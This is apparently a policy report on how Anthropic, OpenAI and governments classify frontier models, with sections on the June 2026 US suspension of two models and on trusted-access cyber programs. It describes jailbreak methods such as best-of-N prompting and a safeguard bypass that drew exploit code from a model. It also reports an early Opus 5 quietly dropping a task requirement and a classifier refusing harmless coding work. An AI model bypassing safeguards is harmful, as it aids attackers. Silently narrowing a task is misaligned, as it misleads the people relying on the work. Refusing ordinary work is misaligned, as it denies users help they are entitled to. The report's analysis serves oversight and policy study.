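The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a smaller gap. It ran an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break through step by step, and the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On one range, Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The ranges were small and had nobody defending them. They test whether a model can find its way through a badly secured network, which most of Anthropic's exploit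 benchmarks do not. Opus 5 could therefore match Mythos 5 at this task and still be worse at attacking a browser.

In biology, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly on Anthropic's automated tests. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and matched or beat it at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble. Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 higher because of how the models behaved on long projects. It gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. In one of its two attempts, Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid the similar protein. In the other, it spent hours re-examining its own checks and delivered nothing. The difference is revealing, but it comes from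 three runs, and the two by Opus 5 used an early version of the model.

Anthropic did not give any of these findings as its reason for leaving Opus 5 off the list. In the one sentence on the subject in its launch announcement, Anthropic says that Opus 5 has no data retention requirement for general access, "consistent with prior Opus models". That reasoning is based on the model's family, so it would apply equally to an Opus model that was more dangerous than Mythos 5.

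The help page's test does not explain the omission either. According to the system card, Opus 5's cyber abilities approached those of Mythos 5 in some cases, so Anthropic gave it cyber safeguards resembling Fable 5's, with an exception that lets all users search source code for flaws. Opus 5 therefore fits the page's description of a model whose capabilities "warrant additional safeguards," but the page says only that Anthropic "may" designate such a model, which leaves the company free not to.

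### Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

The gap in hacking ability would still have been a good reason to treat Opus 5 differently from Mythos 5, but it had closed by 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". The company called it its most powerful model to date, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) points out that its benchmark results largely exceeded those of Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much.

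The results for dangerous abilities matter more here. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research, and differed "only modestly" in biology. It did slightly worse at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

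The help page's definition could justify the omission, since a model that only equals Mythos 5.1 is not a substantial step up from it. But three weeks earlier, Anthropic had designated Mythos 5.1 and described its cyber performance in nearly the same words, as meeting or exceeding that of Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did advance in coding and other fields, but Anthropic also called Opus 5.5 a major step up from Opus 5.

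Anthropic's stated reason for retaining data also seems to apply to Opus 5.5. The company keeps data from Covered Models because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. An attacker can do the same to Opus 5.5 and, judging by Anthropic's own cyber results, would gain at least as much by succeeding. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5's classifiers a wider margin against jailbreaks, which may make up for some of the lost visibility. But it took a similar precaution with Fable 5.1 and still required retention.

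Claude Sonnet 5.5, part of a cheaper line of models, followed on 28 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* that it scored 70.6% on a coding test, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, and that the two scored almost the same on a test of office work. Anthropic still considered Opus 5.5 clearly stronger at open-ended tasks that need sustained judgement. It rated Sonnet 5.5 as comparable to Opus 5 at hacking, and for the first time gave a Sonnet model the kind of cyber restrictions it had reserved for its most capable models, again without designating it.

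### Three readings of "similar"

"Similar" could mean similar overall ability, similar dangerous ability, or membership of the Mythos family. The table compares these readings with what Anthropic did.

| Release | Similar overall? | Similar in dangerous ability? | Mythos family? | Designated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Baseline | Baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | No | No | No | No |
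| Opus 5 | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Probably | About the same as Opus 5 | No | No |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Presumably | Yes | Yes |

Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's range, is also absent from the list, as expected on any reading. Sonnet 5 is another easy case because it produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) introduced Mythos 5.2 as the world's most powerful model, so its designation fits every reading too.

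The overall reading fails on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Reading "similar" as dangerous ability works better and best suits the rule's purpose. It can account for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 if one trusts Anthropic's exploit tests over the British results, but it cannot easily account for Opus 5.5. Only the family reading fits every release, because Anthropic has designated every Fable and Mythos model since June, and no Opus, Sonnet or Haiku model.

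For now, a model's name is the best predictor a customer has of whether it will be covered, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic chooses the names. A customer who knows that all Mythos-class models are covered still can't tell which future models will be Mythos-class. There have also been only three decisions to designate, and Anthropic has never promised to keep Opus models off the list.

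The family may also reflect a real difference in capability that benchmarks miss. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex, and the failed protein campaigns suggest that Opus 5 had not caught up on such tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 was weaker at recalling facts and more prone to making them up, and acknowledged that current benchmarks might not capture all the differences. If Mythos-class models have a general capability that shows only in long projects, it is reasonable to treat them as a class. Anthropic could strengthen this argument by publishing more long-project comparisons, especially for Opus 5.5.

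Applying the launch post literally would also create a practical problem, because the post's baseline is fixed at the level of June 2026 while models at every price keep improving. Sonnet 5.5 costs a fifth as much as Fable 5 and already comes close to Opus 5.5 on some tests. Under a fixed baseline, the retention terms would soon cover most of the models Anthropic sells. A baseline that moved with the best current model would avoid this, but a model could then stop being covered just because a stronger one had appeared, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

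The family reading also has an odd result. Fable 5 is still on the list, although the newer Opus 5.5 is stronger on most of the published evidence, including the hacking tests. Customers who want Fable 5 have to accept the stricter data terms or qualify for an exception.

### Discretion or a published rule

The Opus 5 results show why a simple score would make a bad rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that the model did slightly worse on two benchmarks at its maximum effort setting than at the one below. On FrontierCode, a coding test that penalizes unnecessary changes, it tended to tidy up surrounding code at higher effort. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the lost performance. The official scores on that test are 53.4 for Opus 5 and 53.5 for Fable 5, so that instruction might have reversed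 their order. Anthropic's capability index is steadier, but the company recalculates it as new models arrive, so the meaning of a cutoff of 161 would change slightly between releases.

A developer could also game a published cutoff by tuning a model to score just below it. And a rule based on automated biology tests would have rated Opus 5 as equal to Mythos 5, missing the weakness that only the long project exposed. Dangers also change, so a list of criteria written in June might have been out of date by September. By August, Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds and, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

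So far, Anthropic has also used its discretion to designate fewer models than the launch post's wording calls for, which many customers like. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* listed the absence of Fable 5's "onerous" retention policy as one of Opus 5's attractions. A strict rule based on dangerous ability would probably have covered Opus 5.5, and customers who need zero data retention could not have used it on their usual terms.

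But those customers cannot predict or plan for the terms of the next Opus. Discretion also makes it hard to rule out commercial motives. Anthropic earns money from customers who would refuse a covered model, so it has a reason to keep a strong model off the list. There is no evidence that this influenced its treatment of Opus 5.5, but without a stated test, outsiders have nothing to check the decision against. The danger of gaming is a weaker argument for discretion than it seems, because the company that might tune a model to fit a rule now decides without one.

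A published rule without a numerical cutoff would avoid these objections. Anthropic's weapons thresholds are not numerical, and the company explains in a system card why it thinks a model has or hasn't reached them. It could do the same for Covered Models by describing the abilities that call for retention and publishing a paragraph of reasons whenever it releases a model near the threshold. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic would have to explain why a model that matches Mythos 5.1 at hacking does not need the same monitoring.

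## Who controls the classification, and who can overrule the developer?

Nobody outside Anthropic was responsible for reviewing its decision to leave Opus 5.5 off its list of Covered Models. Most classifications work this way. The developer's staff test the model, a few executives decide what the results mean, and outsiders advise if the developer invites them. Governments can still intervene. In June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch.

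### Inside the companies

At OpenAI, a classification starts with a Capabilities Report, in which staff collect the results of automated tests. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

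This process produces only a recommendation. According to OpenAI, the chief executive or a person they designate makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and report suspected breaches of the framework.

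At OpenAI, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. The board can reverse a decision, order a different course, or delay a release over safety concerns. In 2024, OpenAI made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent and named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The committee can review decisions and demand information, but it learns about a model largely through briefings from the executives whose decisions it oversees.

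Anthropic's scaling policy, in the versions in force during 2025, gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees how the company carries out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors. They did not need approval from either. In February 2026, Anthropic added a review by outside experts for some of its periodic risk reports. The reviewers can publicly disagree with Anthropic's reasoning but can't change the result.

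In its early 2025 framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, named several internal councils that could approve the response to an alert, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Google required one of its governance bodies to accept the safety case before the company released a model that had reached a critical level.

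These procedures make it harder for one enthusiastic manager to approve a model without proper scrutiny, and they leave a written record. But at all three companies, the people who make the final decision before release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### What outside testers can do

The best-known outside testers are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. They can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and report them to the developer and sometimes the public, but none of them can veto a release or a classification.

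Before Fable 5 launched, for example, the British institute, the US government and several private organizations tried to break its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement and released the model anyway. It argued that developers probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, but that it could make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. That position is defensible, but the institute had no say in whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

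CAISI's access to models began as a voluntary arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency access to their major new models before and after release. METR also depends on developers for early access. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

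OpenAI promises outside tests of a model's capabilities only if it thinks a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, is no firmer. Under that framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' views on risks and safeguards.

### The events of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for what it calls "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development belonged in that category. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those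 partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. This category is unrelated to Anthropic's Covered Models, despite the similar name. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, concluded that developers would have little ability to challenge a designation, because the evidence is classified and the order doesn't define the standard.

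Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

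The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a launch partner in Project Glasswing. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the comparison is simple, and others with access to the report could repeat it.

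A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release any new models.

On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

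The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the product that returned was somewhat more restrictive, though it kept the same name. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

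OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest model in the series did not reach the Critical cyber threshold. The model found flaws in two browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

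At the government's request, OpenAI limited access to a narrower tier than it had chosen. The company said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from customers and defenders. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used export law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a single company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But it applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country, and didn't say what military-intelligence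 use the models would have.

A harder problem for the government is that using a model may not be an export at all. The law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or source code. In 2016, the bureau that runs export controls wrote that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

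The government's best reply is that access to a model may give away the technology after all if a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about such copying. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports. It seems odd to treat the possibility of laborious copying as an export in one case and not in the other.

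The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay still found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Anthropic complied the same day. A developer in its position has good reason to comply even if it expects to win in court, because a lawsuit could easily take longer than the 19 days that customers went without Fable 5.

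### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, works on technology policy at the centre, a think tank critical of the administration. He notes that the president disclaimed licensing on 2 June and that ten days later his administration forced two models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted a limited release, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad one. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks that together they do.

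He also accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He worries about power without published rules. Officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other's, or hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to label a "supply chain risk".

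Other critics focused on the lack of a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the complaint that the government had built an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", the worst kind of licensing. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

Just Security, an online journal of national security law, saw some protection in the courts, which it expected to block any permit scheme without a basis in statute. That protection works best against formal rules, because a judge has no order to strike down when officials merely ask and the company agrees, as OpenAI did.

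The word "licensing" fits GPT-5.6 better than it fits later releases. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, it attributed the delay to its own safeguards work and mentioned no government request. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether officials also had to approve the release. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) again used the term "de facto" licensing. The article's open questions included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

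In September, Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. The administration was still refusing to release that information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

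Anthropic and Conner propose much the same remedy. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the restriction and courts could review it, perhaps with Congress able to override it.

### Legal tests that do not use the developer's label

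Legislators in Europe and the United States have written their own tests. Several are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Rule | Which models it covers | Who applies the test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developer notifies; European Commission can designate | Duties to test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
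| EU Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" | Models that add no material risk compared with an already assessed model | Developer, under EU supervision | Lighter testing and reporting |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developer; state attorney general enforces | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California | Developer; state enforces from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports |
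| US executive order of June 2026 | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | NSA director | Voluntary early access for the government |

The European Union's AI Act gives developers the least control over how their models are classified. A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below that threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

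The resulting duties fall on the developer. The classification doesn't determine which customers may use a model, what it may cost or how long the developer keeps their data. But the Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over such models began in August 2026. Europe therefore has an explicit legal route to the kind of withdrawal that the US government had to stretch its export rules to achieve.

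Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows the figure before it sells a model, but it is a crude way to classify models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same training compute but belong to different tiers. The leading developers' main models are almost certainly all above the European threshold, so customers couldn't have used it to predict whether Opus 5.5 would have Fable 5's data terms.

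The "similarly safe or safer" test in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act, is closer to Anthropic's phrase "similar or higher capability". A developer compares its new model with a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model passes for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
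- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

If a model passes, its developer has fewer obligations. OpenAI, for example, does not have to update its safety report on such a model, and the Code waives the independent outside evaluation that would otherwise apply. The developer still makes the comparison, but it must use a specific older model, and European officials can check the result. Anthropic's list includes neither a specific reference model nor a check by officials. On a strict reading, Opus 5.5 might have failed the benchmark condition if Mythos 5.1 had been the reference, because Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test.

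California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. None of these rules requires a company to sell a model to anyone or to withhold it.

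The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, she and legislators agreed to amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

Even a single company can use different thresholds for danger. OpenAI's framework for complying with these laws counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold. For cyberattacks, however, the top risk tier in the compliance framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. The compute figure determines whether the law applies, but much of the classification after that depends on OpenAI's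 own categories.

### Conflicts of interest

Developers benefit from both high and low ratings. Customers and investors see a high rating as a sign that the model is powerful. In its launch announcement for Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" and explained why most people could not have access to it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach the Critical level.

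The developers can reply that a company that only wanted publicity could have promoted its benchmark scores without taking steps that hurt its own business. Anthropic said that keeping customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also paused a large training run after the attack on Hugging Face and did not restart it until 28 August.

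A low rating lets a developer sell to more people with fewer safeguards. In its defense, OpenAI can cite its cautious rating of Astra and its promise to publish the reasoning behind major releases. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5 is harder to defend on those grounds.

The two incentives don't cancel out, because a developer can sometimes satisfy both. It can announce that a model is dangerously capable and then conclude that its safeguards are good enough for general sale. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and OpenAI with Astra. Both companies may have been right, but their decisions to sell the models widely depended on their own judgement of the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI itself decided that this rate was enough, together with the other protections around the model. An outside check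 on the capability rating alone would therefore miss much of the problem.

### What a customer can contest

A customer has no formal role in any of these decisions. OpenAI gives its employees a way to complain about a breach of its framework, but customers have no equivalent under the framework, and Anthropic's page on Covered Models offers no review. A customer can apply for a more permissive tier, but that doesn't change the model's classification. Any right to object to the terms must come from the customer's contract.

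The law gives customers little more recourse. California's attorney general can act against a developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but customers can't sue under that part of the law. In Europe, a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own AI system can complain to the EU's AI Office that the model's developer has broken the AI Act. The complaint would have to identify a breach, and putting a model in a stricter commercial tier doesn't breach the Act.

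Outsiders have been better able to challenge a restriction when the government imposed it. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the United States over the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argued that using a model is not an export, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. A customer who thinks Anthropic has misclassified a model has no comparable official decision to challenge.

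A developer's board, governments and, in Europe, the Commission can stop or narrow a release. Of these, only the board has a recognized power to make the developer move a model into a more open tier. A bank that wants Fable 5 without data retention, or a security team that wants it without the cyber classifiers, has to persuade Anthropic.

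## What must a customer do to get into a restricted tier?

A security team applies to the developer's trusted access program. The developer asks who the applicant is, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts, then decides whether to grant access. OpenAI has two Daybreak tiers above ordinary access and requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized for hacking work. Anthropic's program for security professionals had one level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company introduced three (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Google's program is called Fairwind.

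These are the current conditions for the cybersecurity tiers, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page:

| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What approval unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults and organizations | Identity, account security, intended use | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | Specialized cyber models |
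| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Separate approval with stronger verification | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models, including Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Organizations with Red | Approval for this model, plus a security setup | GPT-6 Cyber | Some high-risk requests |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, basic security controls | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, exploit development |
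| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 75 users | Background checks, evidence of the team's work | Penetration testing, exploit development | The most severe techniques, tests of critical infrastructure |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Anthropic's general prohibitions |

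Customers without approval can still use OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary models for some security work. Both companies' models will review code, patch it and help plan for threats, and Anthropic's will also sort through security alerts. Even the highest tiers have limits. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) at every level, and its cyber tiers leave the biology safeguards on.

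### An individual application to Daybreak Blue

Suppose an independent researcher wants OpenAI's models to help her analyse malware. She must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. She then goes through these steps:

1. She turns on Advanced Account Security, which requires at least two secure ways of signing in. For Daybreak, one must be a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard, a small device that proves to the website that its owner is signing in. A passkey stored in software can be the second method, but it can't replace the device.
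2. She saves a set of recovery keys, and OpenAI signs her out everywhere. From then on she can't sign in with a password or with a code sent by email or text. If she loses both her sign-in methods and her recovery keys, she may lose the account.
3. She verifies her identity.
4. She chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak, which is a separate step from registering it for sign-in.
5. OpenAI decides. It considers her identity, the risks, her intended use and her "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Completing the earlier steps does not guarantee approval.

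Daybreak is off by default, even after a customer is approved. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the customer has to switch it on before making a request. Otherwise, the standard safeguards apply.

Users can also lose approval through no fault of their own. In August 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized and emailed those users asking them to verify again, but it judged them under its current requirements and did not promise to restore their access. At the time, applicants who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal, and support staff could not override or explain a result. Anthropic, by contrast, lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

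OpenAI uses a system around the model to screen requests and also trains the model to refuse some of them. When OpenAI launched the two tiers in August, Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that this made little difference to advanced work. OpenAI wrote a set of requests that involved, for example, bypassing authentication or combining several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%.

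OpenAI chose requests of the kind Red is meant for, so the test is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response. But it shows what individuals are missing, because with a few exceptions they can't get Red. Blue also doesn't affect refusals by Astra.

The specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, did worse than ordinary Sol in another of OpenAI's tests, which asked models to find flaws in a codebase and write them up. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6 Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

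### Conditions for organizations

An organization may use Daybreak only for its own internal security work. It can't resell the access, build it into a product or let outsiders use it, and it may test only systems it owns or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI approves a particular organization or workspace, and an administrator then turns Daybreak on for the employees and API projects that need it. An organization that also serves its customers through OpenAI's API must keep that traffic in separate projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved internet addresses.

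OpenAI warns that a "commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access". This policy is reasonable for a security check, since an attacker can have money too, but it means a company that needs Daybreak Red should get approval before it commits to spending.

Anthropic accepts one application per organization, which an owner or administrator must submit and can't later edit or withdraw. For Defense Access, the organization must confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials its software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant authentication, along with background checks, devices the organization controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

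Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do this kind of work. A company with its own testers needs evidence of a serious security program, such as a recognized certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, and show the testers' qualifications, published work or a redacted report. A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single item, such as professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough for either type of applicant.

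Once approved, an organization must stay within the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access in Anthropic's developer console. If it exceeds the limit, every workspace loses its special access until the organization is back within it. Administrators count towards the total.

A security firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs a second approval for each service. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff run the model and the client gets only finished work. It has also begun to accept defensive products that use Claude, if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model.

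Anthropic may turn an organization down for reasons that better paperwork wouldn't change. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page lists the organization's legal environment, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access, and the risk that the capabilities end up elsewhere. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

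Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants for the higher tiers can use a lower tier while they wait if they qualify for it.

Even two days is a long time during an attack. After Anthropic's models refused to help respond to the July break-in, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, blamed Hugging Face for apparently relying on the commercial version of Claude instead of joining the verification program. That seems a little harsh on a company in an emergency, but the case does show why a security team should apply before it needs access.

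### Programs for biologists

Biologists apply separately, through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, while the other safeguards stay on. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the program had enrolled only its first participants, and the model was available only to a set of US organizations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Life scientists can now also apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

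OpenAI's biology program is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge could be used for medicine or weapons. On the application form, OpenAI lists permitted uses such as vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching, and asks about internal safeguards, including channels for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by insiders.

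A university laboratory may already have all of this, but a biologist working alone has no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's program has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue, where individuals can apply for themselves.

### Refusals and fallback outside the programs

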